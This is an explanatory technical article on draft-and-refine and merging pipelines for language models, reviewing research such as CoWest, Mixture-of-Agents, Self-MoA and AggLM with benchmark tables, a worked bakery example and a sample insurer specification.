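# Draft-and-refine pipelines: when a stronger language model merges weak drafts, and whether revision corrects errors

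## What a draft-and-refine pipeline is

A draft-and-refine pipeline answers a question with two or more calls to a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece), where an ordinary chatbot would use one. First, a model called the *drafter* writes an answer. Then another model, the *refiner*, which is usually stronger, reads the question and the draft and writes the version that the user gets. Like an editor reworking a junior colleague's copy, the refiner can revise the draft or discard it and write a new answer from scratch, without anyone noticing.

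Companies already sell such pipelines. In March 2026 Microsoft added a mode called Critique to Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that compiles reports from the web and a user's work files. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, a GPT model from OpenAI generates the report and a Claude model from Anthropic then gives it a second pass. Two months later OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many firms' models through one interface, launched a product with more drafters. Thomas (2026) describes it in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*. A panel of models researches the same question in parallel, a judge model lists where their reports agree and where they contradict each other, and one more model call writes the final answer.

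Neither system retrains a model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods like these as "inference refinement", which improves a model's output without changing its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Whatever the second pass adds must therefore come from abilities the refiner already had, from the draft, or from something else in the text it receives.

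### Prompt, context and sampling

That text is the *prompt*. A refiner's prompt normally contains instructions, the question and the draft. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) prints its prompt for multiple-choice questions, which has the question and an "answer attempt". Its instructions are to identify errors in the reasoning or the chosen letter, then "provide your own best answer". The last instruction lets the refiner either correct the attempt or ignore it. The paper's prompt for a *direct answer*, which the refiner produces from the question alone, has no draft and no mention of reviewing.

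The *context window* is the amount of text a model can look back on while it writes, which Anthropic's *Glossary* likens to working memory. In a pipeline, the refiner has only the text of the draft to work from. So if the drafter tried two other approaches first, or opened a web page that contradicted its answer, the refiner has no access to that unless the builder pastes it in.

Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. According to Google Cloud's *Generative AI glossary*, the bill depends on both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. A builder therefore pays for a draft twice, once when the drafter writes it and again when the refiner reads it.

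At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. This is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low values favor the most likely tokens, and higher values give more varied text. Sampling lets a single model write five different drafts of one answer. It also makes the effect of revision harder to measure, because the same refiner with the same prompt may be right on one run and wrong on the next. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. An answer that changes from wrong to right on the second pass may have changed only because it was sampled again.

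### Three forms

The pipeline comes in three main forms:

- A stronger model revises one draft from a weaker model.
- A refiner merges several drafts, writing one new answer from all of them.
- A model revises its own earlier output, which is *self-correction*.

*Merging* can take a single call. In the "direct fusion" arm of *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), one model receives the question and three candidate answers, labelled only A, B and C, and writes the final answer. Mixture-of-Agents, a better-known design, stacks such merges in layers. Self-correction needs no second model. Self-Refine made it popular in 2023, and researchers have argued about it ever since. Early methods suggested that models could improve their own answers, as *RefineBench* (2025) recounts, but later analyses suggested that they could not.

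The model that refines the drafts is usually stronger than the models that wrote them, but not always. One of OpenRouter's panels uses Gemini 3 Flash both as a drafter and as the model that combines the reports, and Ning and colleagues ran their pairs in both orders, with the weak model first and with the strong model first.

### What the pipeline is not

Speculative decoding also uses drafts, but its purpose is to speed up generation. A language model normally produces one token per pass through its network, and with a large model each pass is slow. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens ahead. The large model checks all of them in one pass, keeps those before the first it rejects, and discards the rest. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) presented this as a way to sample faster "without any changes to the outputs". The checking rule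 accepts and rejects tokens at the rates needed for the finished text to follow the large model's own probabilities. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that this holds however far the small model's guesses diverge from the large model's. A poor draft therefore slows generation but doesn't lower the quality of the text.

In a draft-and-refine pipeline, a poor draft can make the final answer worse. The pipeline puts the draft in the refiner's prompt to influence its output, and the draft shifts the probabilities of everything the refiner writes.

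Best-of-N and majority vote are closer relatives, since they too begin with several drafts. The difference is that they pick one and write nothing new. *Best-of-N* has a scorer $S$ rate each candidate $y$ in the pool $Y$ for the question $x$, and returns the top one:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} S(y, x)$$

Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, set this beside merging, where a model $F$ reads the question and the whole pool and generates something of its own:

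$$y^* = F(x, Y)$$

Merging candidate answers can sometimes produce an answer better than the best candidate, which selecting one of them cannot do. When Khairi and colleagues had Cohere's Command A merge five of its own translations, the merged translation scored higher than the best of the five in three of ten target languages (German, Russian and Chinese).

*Majority vote* counts how often each final answer occurs among the drafts and returns the commonest. It suits questions with short answers that a program can compare, and it works when the right answer is the likeliest one. When a wrong answer is likelier, more drafts make things worse. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound: if the right answer turns up with probability $p_r$ and some wrong answer with a higher probability $p_w$, the chance that a vote over $N$ drafts picks the right one is at most

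$$e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p_r}\right)^2}$$

With $p_r = 0.3$, $p_w = 0.5$ and a hundred drafts, that comes to about 8%, even though about thirty of the drafts are correct. A refiner that reads the working might identify the better argument in those thirty. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model for this task, and it recovered correct answers that the vote would discard.

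### A small example

Take an invented word problem. *A bakery bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls. It sells 120 rolls in the morning and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does it fill?* The answer is 8. Two cheap drafters try it:

> **Draft 1.** 14 × 12 = 156. 156 − 120 = 36. 36 ÷ 6 = 6. The bakery fills 6 bags.
>
> **Draft 2.** 14 × 12 = 168. 168 − 120 = 48. The bakery fills 48 bags.

Draft 1 gets the multiplication wrong and everything after it right. Draft 2 multiplies correctly and then forgets to divide by the size of a bag. Majority vote and best-of-N can return 6 or 48 and nothing else. A refiner has more room, and here are three things it might do:

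| What the refiner does | What it writes |
|---|---|
| Polishes Draft 1 | The bakery starts the day with 156 rolls. Once it has sold 120, it has 36 left, which fill exactly 6 bags. |
| Repairs the drafts, taking 168 from Draft 2 and the division from Draft 1 | 14 × 12 = 168. 168 − 120 = 48. 48 ÷ 6 = 8. The bakery fills 8 bags. |
| Ignores both drafts and solves the problem again | 14 × 12 = 168. 168 − 120 = 48. 48 ÷ 6 = 8. The bakery fills 8 bags. |

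The polished answer is the most pleasant to read, but it is wrong. Anyone with an answer key will catch the error, though a judge who scores for clarity might not. The other two answers are identical, character for character. An answer key can't distinguish repair from *re-solving* (the bottom row), and in this example, reading the working doesn't help either.

Whether the refiner repairs the drafts or solves the problem again matters even when both methods give the right answer. If the refiner solves the problem again, the builder can delete the drafters and lose nothing, but if it repairs the drafts, deleting the drafters will lower accuracy, most of all on questions too hard for the refiner to solve alone.

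Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, illustrates the same ambiguity with 6 × 7 and then measures it on sixty real contest mathematics problems, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters. When all four candidate solutions in the prompt were wrong, the model still reached the right answer 15.5% of the time. Given the problem alone, it did so 27.7% of the time. A few of the successes with wrong candidates may have been genuine repairs, since the model had no correct answer to copy, but on balance those candidates did harm. With two or more correct candidates in the prompt, the model did better than it did from the problem alone. The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, but the same comparison can test whether drafts help or harm them.

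### Why people build them

One reason to use such a pipeline is cost, since a cheap model can do the long first stretch of work and leave the expensive model less to write. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, where the same model drafted and refined, the model wrote 1,737 tokens on average when its prompt included four wrong candidates, compared with 8,310 when it had only the problem. But it also read 18,722 tokens instead of 218, and these figures leave out the cost of producing the candidates, so the saving depends on how cheap the drafter is.

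OpenRouter went further and had cheap models do the final writing too. Thomas reports that a panel of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 63.8% on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks that a judge model grades against detailed checklists. GPT-5.5 alone scored 60.4%. Thomas calls the panel a budget one but gives no price per task.

The same results can be used to argue for combining different models. None of the three budget models scored above 42.0% alone, so the merged report beat its best contributor by more than twenty points. Different models find different sources and make different mistakes, and a merger can keep what each got right. Khairi and colleagues object to best-of-N because it discards this material. This explanation is plausible, especially when checklists reward coverage. But the panel also ran several times as many calls and searches as any single model,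 so some of the gain probably came from the extra effort. Thomas reports no run that gave Gemini 3 Flash the same extra effort by itself.

Some builders want each drafter to specialize in what it does best. OpenRouter's evidence for this is mixed. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 raised the score on academic tasks by 2.4 points, lowered it on general knowledge by 2.7, and left the total almost unchanged (65.9% against 66.0%). Differences that small could be noise. If they are real, a specialist helps only if the builder knows which questions to send it.

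*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), by the Microsoft author gauravanand, argues for a second look through Critique, in which one model explores and writes, and another checks the sources, looks for gaps and requires a citation for every key claim. On DRACO, Critique beat the single-model version of Researcher by 3.33 points on breadth and depth, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy. The reviewer generates a new version of the report, although the post says the review works "without turning the reviewer into a second author". Microsoft published no score for the reviewing model writing a report alone, so the gain could come from checking or from having a different author.

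All of these reasons can be sound and the pipeline can still be a bad idea. Two questions decide the matter for a builder.

The second pass improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Ning and colleagues describe a case in which the weak drafter had the right answer and the stronger model replaced it with a wrong one. If most drafts were already right, a refiner that corrects half of the wrong ones can still leave accuracy unchanged by introducing errors into a few of the right ones.

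A draft-and-refine pipeline can be less accurate than the strong model answering directly. Ning and colleagues tested one on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the drafts and Gemini 3 Flash revising them. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4% after revision, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.9% when given only the questions.

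## Setting up the pipeline: the drafter, the handover and the refiner's instructions

### Choosing the drafter

A builder first has to decide which model writes the draft. A cheap general model needs no training, but if it is weaker than its refiner at everything, it seldom writes anything the refiner couldn't have written alone, as GPT-4o-mini's drafts for Gemini 3 Flash illustrate. A small model trained in one domain might add something the refiner couldn't. *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical argument for the specialist. Companies can't change the parameters of a model like GPT-4, and they may not want to train an outside firm's model on private data. They can train a small open model themselves, though its drafts still go to the large one.

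Jiao and colleagues' method, CoWest, pairs Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4. The small model drafts an explanation and an answer, and the large one looks for gaps in the reasoning and writes the final version. Jiao and colleagues tested the method on questions about imagined changes to the facts (such as which horse would have won the 2022 Grand National if the winner hadn't), medical exam questions, and an ethics task that involved sorting chatbot replies by how unsafe the conversation is. For the ethics task, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of GPT-4.

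The drafter's training has two stages. It first learns the domain from questions with known answers. Then it learns which drafts help its refiner:

1. The large model answers a training question $x$ alone, giving a direct answer $z$.
2. The small model writes five drafts, and the large model refines each draft $y$ into a final answer.
3. An evaluator $E$, which is the large model again, scores every answer from 1 to 10 against the known one.
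4. A draft counts as good if the refined answer outscored the direct answer, and as bad if it didn't.

In symbols, with $\pi_s \circ y$ for the large model's refinement of the draft, a draft is good when

$$\Delta = E(\pi_s \circ y,\, x) - E(z,\, x) > 0$$

Each good draft $y_+$ then forms a pair with a bad one $y_-$ for the same question. A technique called direct preference optimization adjusts the drafter to lower this loss:

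$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_-}{r_+}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $r_+$ is the probability the drafter in training gives the good draft, divided by the probability it gave that draft before this stage. The ratio $r_-$ is defined the same way for the bad draft, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as good drafts become more likely and bad drafts less likely.

A correct draft counts as bad if the large model would have scored just as well without it. If the large model's direct answer already earned a 10, no draft can beat it, so the question produces no training pairs. The direct answer is a single random sample, so when it happens to be poor, a useless draft can look helpful.

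The scores below are percentages of exactly matching answers for the counterfactual questions and of correct answers for the other two tasks.

| System | Counterfactuals | Medicine | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone, after the first stage | 69.71 | 73.08 | 64.29 |
| General model alone, reasoning step by step | 57.42 | 71.80 | 39.00 |
| General model revising its own answer | 61.54 | 72.95 | 38.16 |
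| CoWest pair | 75.85 | 75.10 | 68.33 |

The "weak" drafter in this pair beat the general model on all three tasks. Compared with the general model reasoning alone, the pair gained 18 points on counterfactuals and 29 on ethics, but most of that came from training the specialist. The refiner's contribution is the difference between the first and last rows (6.1, 2.0 and 4.0 points), which also includes any gain from the second training stage. Comparing such a pipeline only with the general model therefore gives the refining far too much credit.

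GPT-4 is also an old refiner. A leading 2026 model has more medical knowledge, so a specialist trained on public exam questions would probably add less to it. This doesn't apply to a specialist trained on a firm's private records, which aren't in general models' training data.

The helper can write advice instead of a draft. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a small open model write advice on each question for a large model that they couldn't retrain. They tested this on tax returns, where the large model works out the tax due from a person's details and the filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor, and 76.8% after the advisor had trained on whether the final answers were correct. The same advisor raised the newer GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never worked with that model in training. The test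 set had only 25 returns, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable, but the drop of nearly thirteen points is a reason to check that an untrained advisor helps before relying on it.

The helper's training signal also matters. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a trained advisor raised a model's coverage of the essential points in its answers from 53.9% to 59.9%. A further round of training, which rewarded advice for resembling a teacher model's advice, increased the reward but did not improve the answers. CoWest and Asawa's method both avoid this problem by scoring the refiner's final output.

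Sampling several drafts from one small model may add little variety. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that nearly all of such a model's answers to an open-ended question meant the same thing, and that raising the temperature increased variety but lowered quality. Using different models is a safer way to get varied drafts.

A large model can still gain from merging its own samples. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built for law, tax and journalism by further training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B. The model writes three candidate answers, and a fourth call merges them. This raised scores by 1.4 to 8.8 points over a single answer, with the largest gain on tax questions (from 44.0% to 52.8%). Doubling the number of calls from four to eight brought no further gain on four of the five groups of tests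 where it was tried. Merging helped the original open model more than the trained one (by 6.1 points on average against 2.0), but the trained model still scored slightly higher with a single answer than the original did with merging (71.9 against 71.2). Builders who can afford to train the main model may therefore want to consider that before paying for four calls on every question.

### What the refiner gets to see

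The refiner should get whatever the drafter worked from. Without the source, it can check whether a draft contradicts itself, but it can check facts only against its own memory. In Thomson's merging step, the model receives the whole conversation, including earlier turns and the operator's standing instructions. CoWest's refiner gets the question and any accompanying passage. If a long source costs too much to include or doesn't fit in the context window, the refiner has to work from a summary, and it can't tell whether that summary is wrong.

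Whether to include the drafter's reasoning is less clear. Jiao and colleagues compared three kinds of draft: a bare answer, background knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning with an answer. Reasoning worked best, most visibly on ethics and counterfactuals, though the format made little difference in medicine. The advantage of reasoning makes sense, because a refiner can find a mistake in a calculation only if the draft shows the calculation.

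One of their examples is less reassuring. The question is which bacterial meningitis goes with subdural effusion, a build-up of fluid beneath the brain's outer membrane. GPT-4 alone wrongly chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The specialist's draft explained which bacteria infect children at which ages, without mentioning effusions, then chose *H. influenzae*, the right answer. GPT-4 switched to *H. influenzae* and wrote that this bacterium often causes effusions. It seems to have taken the answer from the draft and supplied its own reason. That worked because the draft's answer was right, but GPT-4 might have defended a wrong answer just as fluently.

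Chen and colleagues include the candidates' reasoning where they think it will inform the merged answer, and remove it for legal reasoning tasks. They report no scores comparing the two approaches on the same tasks, so a builder has to run that test.

Thomson wraps its reasoning in special markers that separate it from the answer. When several candidates were pasted into one prompt with their reasoning, these markers often confused the merging model. Chen and colleagues now use a program to replace the markers before the merging call with plain labels such as "Generation 1 reasoning:" and "Generation 1 answer:", numbered by candidate. The program changes a candidate only if both the opening and closing markers are present. It also shuffles the candidates, because a model may favor whichever comes first or last, and records the order for later analysis.

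The last decision is what to tell the refiner about the draft's author, and systems differ widely on this. Jiao and colleagues call the draft the output of an "expert model", while Chen and colleagues label the drafts only "Generated Texts". A prompt in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), on training models that read images, calls the draft a "WRONG attempt", which is accurate there because the correct solution appears next to it. Such labels encourage the refiner to defer to a draft described as expert and to change one described as wrong. Jiao and colleagues didn't test another label, so their results don't show how much "expert" mattered. Unless the builder has good evidence about a drafter's accuracy, a neutral word like "attempt" is safer.

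### What the refiner has to do

The simplest instruction, "Improve this draft", is so vague that a refiner can follow it by just tidying sentences. Asking for criticism before the rewrite at least makes the refiner look for faults, and it leaves a record that a person can read when something goes wrong. A separate model can also write the criticism, as in a second design by Asawa and colleagues. This design takes three calls: the large model answers, the advisor comments, and the large model revises. They found that it worked better on complex tasks, including the tax returns, since starting from the large model's own attempt limits the harm from bad advice.

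When there are several drafts, the refiner has to merge them. Chen and colleagues ask for the merged answer directly, without a written comparison of the drafts. Thomson can still compare them in its private reasoning before it answers, so the user doesn't have to read a review of three texts. For a model that doesn't reason before answering, a separate comparison step is probably worth adding.

In the merged answers, the model wrote phrases such as "combining the best of both responses", which make no sense to a user who saw only one response. It also copied the candidates' layout. The prompt now includes an instruction to answer as if addressing the task directly, without mentioning earlier generations, and a rule that "only the Task Input's format constraints apply to your output".

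The more consequential choice is whether the refiner may discard the draft. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, take a strict line in a system from Google that writes research reports. Their merging prompt for search answers ends with "Do NOT use other information". The four prompts compare as follows:

| Prompt | Main instruction | Freedom to depart from the draft | If drafts conflict |
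|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Use the draft if it is helpful and correct | Full: otherwise answer from own knowledge | Only one draft |
| *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* | Repair the wrong attempt | Little: no copying the correct solution in its place | Only one draft |
| Chen and colleagues | Combine the strengths of each text | No rule | No rule |
| Han and colleagues | Combine the candidates into one answer | None: only what the candidates contain | Reconcile them logically |

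Each of these fits its task. Han's candidates are summaries of web searches, and a model that adds facts from memory would mix unsourced claims with sourced ones. The same rule would be a mistake in arithmetic. Together, the two bakery drafts happened to contain all the pieces of the right answer, but if both had multiplied wrongly, a refiner that strictly followed the rule would have had to repeat the error.

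The instruction "Combine the strengths of each" has a different fault, because it implies that every draft has strengths. A draft can be entirely worthless, so the prompt should let the refiner discard it. The refiner may then just solve the problem from scratch, but that is still better than being required to keep a wrong answer.

The instructions also need to give the refiner a criterion for resolving conflicts between drafts. A refiner told only to "reconcile" them can write a sentence halfway between two claims when one of them is false. It should follow the source if there is one, and otherwise it can rework the disputed step. Counting drafts is a poor tie-breaker if they all come from one model, since they're likely to share its mistakes.

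A small refiner will probably need a longer, more detailed prompt than a large one. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* reports that short revision prompts worked well with models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but that prompts with detailed rules worked better than short ones with models of 3 and 7 billion.

### One round or many

CoWest makes one pass. Han and colleagues allow up to twenty, and they borrow the idea from diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. The noise here is whatever is vague, missing or wrong in a first draft. Han and colleagues built the system on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it works like this:

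1. The model writes a research plan, and a first draft of the report mostly from memory.
2. It reads the question, the plan, the current draft and all earlier searches, and writes a new search question aimed at a gap in the draft.
3. A search step finds documents through Google and condenses them into an answer.
4. The model revises the draft with that answer, adding details or checking what is already there.
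5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model decides to stop or reaches the limit of twenty.
6. A final call writes the report from all the search answers and revisions.

A second mechanism, "self-evolution", works on the individual pieces. The system writes several versions of a piece, has a judge model score and criticize each, revises them, and merges the results with the prompt described above. In the settings Han and colleagues found best, the system skips much of this process. It writes five versions of each search question and three of each search answer, and merges them without criticism or revision. It writes one version of the plan and revises it once. It does the same for the final report when the task is a long report, but for short factual questions it writes five versions and revises none.

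They added the parts one at a time. The two win-rate columns show how often a judge model preferred the system's report to one from OpenAI's Deep Research. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions; on 200 HLE questions that need searching; and on GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants.

| System | LongForm Research, win rate | DeepConsult, win rate | HLE, search questions | HLE, full | GAIA |
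|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 20.9 | 57.0 |
| With a search tool | 35.0 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 61.8 |
| With a plan and repeated search | 39.4 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 61.8 |
| With self-evolution | 60.9 | 59.8 | 30.6 | 29.4 | 63.0 |
| With the evolving draft | 69.1 | 74.5 | 33.9 | 34.3 | 69.1 |

OpenAI's system scored 29.1, 26.6 and 67.4 on the three sets of questions, so the full version beat it everywhere.

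On the questions that need searching, most of the accuracy gain came from retrieval. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points before the system revised any drafts, and by another 7.1 points after that. Win rates for reports rose more from self-evolution, which added 21.5 and 35.3 points after search and planning had added 8.4 and 6.9. Self-evolution raised the share of correct answers by only 0.8 to 3.8 points.

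The judging may be part of the explanation. During self-evolution, a judge model scores pieces for qualities such as helpfulness and comprehensiveness, and the system revises them to raise those scores. The final comparison between reports uses the same two qualities. The reports may have improved, but they may also have become better suited to that kind of judge. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched human raters 60.8% of the time, while two humans matched each other 69.0% of the time. Self-evolution also does more than rewrite, since writing five versions of each search question brings in more material.

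The last row is similarly ambiguous. The evolving draft added 3.3 to 6.1 points of accuracy, but it both steered the searches and was rewritten after each one. There is decent evidence that the steering mattered. Search questions covered over 12 percentage points more new ground with the draft than without it, and nine steps with a draft beat twenty steps without one by 4.2 points in win rate. There is no such evidence for the rewriting, because Han and colleagues didn't run the loop with search turned off, or let the first draft steer the searches without revising it. They cite earlier work saying that a model improves its own output slowly without outside material, which is why they built retrieval into every step.

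An extra round is probably worth running when it adds information the previous round didn't have. In programming, that could be a test result, which can also be used to decide when to stop the loop. The evidence for having the same refiner reread the same text is much weaker.

### A sample specification

Suppose an insurer wants to answer staff questions about its policies, using a few pages of policy text for each question. The settings below specify an option for every choice discussed so far. They are a starting point, because nobody has tested this exact combination.

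| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | One small model trained on the insurer's past answers, and two cheap general models from different makers | Different knowledge and different mistakes |
| Training | CoWest's two stages for the specialist, scoring each draft against the average of three direct answers | One unlucky direct answer can't make a useless draft look good |
| Refiner | The strongest general model the budget allows | It has to catch errors in all three drafts |
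| Handover | The question, the full policy text, and each draft's reasoning and answer under plain labels | The refiner can check facts as well as logic |
| Order and authorship | Shuffled, with the order on record and no model names | No favored position and no "expert" to defer to |
| Task | Check the drafts against the text, then write one complete new answer | The policy text decides conflicts |
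| Discarding drafts | Allowed, for one draft or all three | All three may be wrong |
| Rounds | One | A second round would bring no new information |
| Control | A direct answer, with the same policy text, for one question in ten | Shows whether the drafts earn their cost |

The refiner's prompt could then read:

> Answer the question using the policy text. Below are three attempts in random order, each with its reasoning and answer. Some or all may be wrong. Check their claims against the policy text. Where they disagree, follow the text, even if most attempts contradict it. If none is right, write your own answer. If the text does not settle the question, say so. Use the format the question asks for, and do not mention the attempts.

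## Merging several drafts into one answer

The insurer's refiner reads three drafts and writes a new answer. A majority vote over the drafts takes almost no compute, so the extra model call is worthwhile only if it can produce correct answers that none of the drafts contain.

A merged letter to a customer can be better than any single draft, because it can take a clear explanation of the exclusions from one draft and the correct deadline from another. When a question has a single right answer and any draft gets it right, merging can't improve on a perfect chooser, which would pick that draft. Combining parts has an advantage only when every draft is wrong, as with the bakery's 6 and 48 bags.

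*Pass@N* is the share of questions on which at least one of $N$ drafts is right. A method that only picks one of the drafts cannot score higher than this. A model that merges drafts and beats majority vote but scores below pass@N may simply be better at picking the right draft.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, made merging popular. It stacks models in layers:

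1. Every model in the first layer answers the question.
2. Every model in the next layer reads the question and all of those answers, and writes a new one.
3. After the last full layer, a single model, the aggregator, merges the latest answers into the final one.

The standard version used two layers of six open models, followed by Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the aggregator, for a total of thirteen calls per question. The merging prompt warns that some answers may be "biased or incorrect" and tells the model not to copy them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests, a judge built on GPT-4 preferred this system's replies to GPT-4's 65.1% of the time, after a correction for length. GPT-4o, then the leader, scored 57.5%.

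Wang and colleagues also had the aggregator pick one of the drafts, and merging did clearly better. This was early evidence that merging adds something that choosing a draft can't. But the judge rated replies by preference, so an aggregator that only tidied the best draft and added a few points from the others could also have won. The merged replies did tend to share more wording with the drafts the judge rated highest.

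They also argued for using a variety of models to write the drafts. Drafts from six different models led to a score of 61.3%, compared with 56.7% for six drafts from one model. That one model was apparently Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, since another table in the paper lists the same score for it as the only drafter. In that table, WizardLM 8x22B as the only drafter scored 63.8%, higher than the six-model mixture, so the paper already contained evidence against variety.

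Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) focused on that comparison in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They took six drafts from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, and kept the same aggregator. This scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture with the same number of layers. In their method, called Self-MoA, one model writes all the drafts, but a different model can merge them.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on tasks with definite answers: MMLU-redux (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), CRUX (predicting what short Python functions take in or return) and MATH (competition problems). They used three small models, each the best at one task, and tried 13 mixtures. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

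| System | MMLU-redux | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six drafts from the best model, merged by Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Drafts from the best model, merged by that model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Merging drafts from one good model worked better than merging drafts from any mixture of models, but the first row makes merging itself look less useful. On CRUX and MATH, the best mixture did worse than a single call to the specialist model for that task. On MATH, even the specialist merging its own drafts gained only 0.2 points, using three drafts because its context window was short.

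A builder also has to know which specialist is best for each question. When Li and colleagues averaged over all three tasks, as if the questions came without task labels, the best mixture (60.0%) effectively tied with six drafts from the best all-round model (59.7%).

To separate the two influences, they fitted a straight-line formula to about 70 sets of drafts per benchmark:

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

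Here $t$ is the accuracy of the merged answers and $q$ is the average accuracy of the drafters. The diversity $d$ is the Vendi Score, an estimate of how many truly different answers a set contains. Li and colleagues rescaled $q$ and $d$ so that one unit of each is one standard deviation, which makes the coefficients comparable. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $t$ that the formula accounts for.

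| Benchmark | Quality ($\alpha$) | Diversity ($\beta$) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-redux | 2.56 | 1.84 | 0.77 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 0.76 |

Draft quality and diversity both help, but quality helps 1.4 to 3.2 times as much. That ratio won't necessarily hold for other models, because these drafters varied so widely in quality (from 27.9% to 49.5% on CRUX) that one standard deviation was a large step. Among drafters of nearly equal quality, diversity would explain more of the difference in results.

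A merging model may gain most from drafts by a model unlike itself, even if all the drafts come from that one model, though only two cases suggest this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct are about equal on MMLU-redux. Qwen scored 69.0% when it merged six of its own drafts, 70.7% with three from each model, and 71.3% with six from Llama. Wang and colleagues' aggregator also did better with drafts from Llama 3 70B than with its own (60.6% against 56.7%), even though Llama was the weaker model on that benchmark.

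### Training a model to merge

Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM, the model that recovers correct answers a vote would discard. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model that also wrote the drafts. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for a gain, that the merging model was stronger than the drafting model.

The prompt contains the problem and eight solutions. It warns: "It is possible that any, all, or none of these solutions are correct". It then asks the model to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. Training worked like this:

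1. The drafter wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 maths problems, and the researchers split them into sets of eight.
2. They labelled a set hard if its commonest answer was wrong, and easy otherwise.
3. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones.
4. For each set, the merger wrote eight answers. An answer $\tilde{y}$ earned a reward of 1 if it matched the known answer $y^*$ and 0 if it didn't:

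$$r(\tilde{y}) = \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y} = y^*]$$

5. The training algorithm made answers that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The balance between easy and hard sets in step 3 matters a lot. On an easy set, a model can earn the reward by copying the most common answer, so it learns little. On a hard set, all eight attempts often fail. When they do, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing. On AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics exam, the untrained model scored 44.9%. Training on hard sets alone raised the score to 46.1%, keeping every easy set raised it to 46.7%, and using one easy set for every two hard ones raised it to 50.0%. With only one easy set for every twenty hard ones, it still reached 48.7%.

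The next table also includes HMMT25, a harder student tournament, and drafts from the larger Qwen3-8B. The merger is a 1.7-billion-parameter model throughout.

| Method, with eight drafts | AIME25, 1.7B drafts | HMMT25, 1.7B drafts | AIME25, 8B drafts | HMMT25, 8B drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 35.7 | 22.8 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| Best-of-8, 72B scorer | 40.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | 45.9 | 26.7 | 78.7 | 56.4 |
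| Untrained merging | 44.9 | 27.9 | 76.7 | 57.6 |
| Trained merging | 50.0 | 32.1 | 79.7 | 60.7 |
| At least one draft right | 61.4 | 44.3 | 83.5 | 65.5 |

On AIME25, a small model that had not been trained to merge drafts did no better than a majority vote over their answers. Training raised its score by five points, to four points above the vote. The trained model also beat the vote on drafts from a much stronger model, but by only one point on AIME25. Each competition has only 30 problems. Zhao and colleagues averaged over many runs, which reduces the random variation from sampling but not the effect of which problems were chosen.

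The last row shows how much the drafts have in common. If every AIME25 problem were equally hard for Qwen3-1.7B, the chance of at least one right draft in eight would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.357)^8 \approx 97\%$$

The actual figure is 61.4%, because the drafts often fail on the same problems. More samples from the same model therefore help less than they would if the drafts failed independently.

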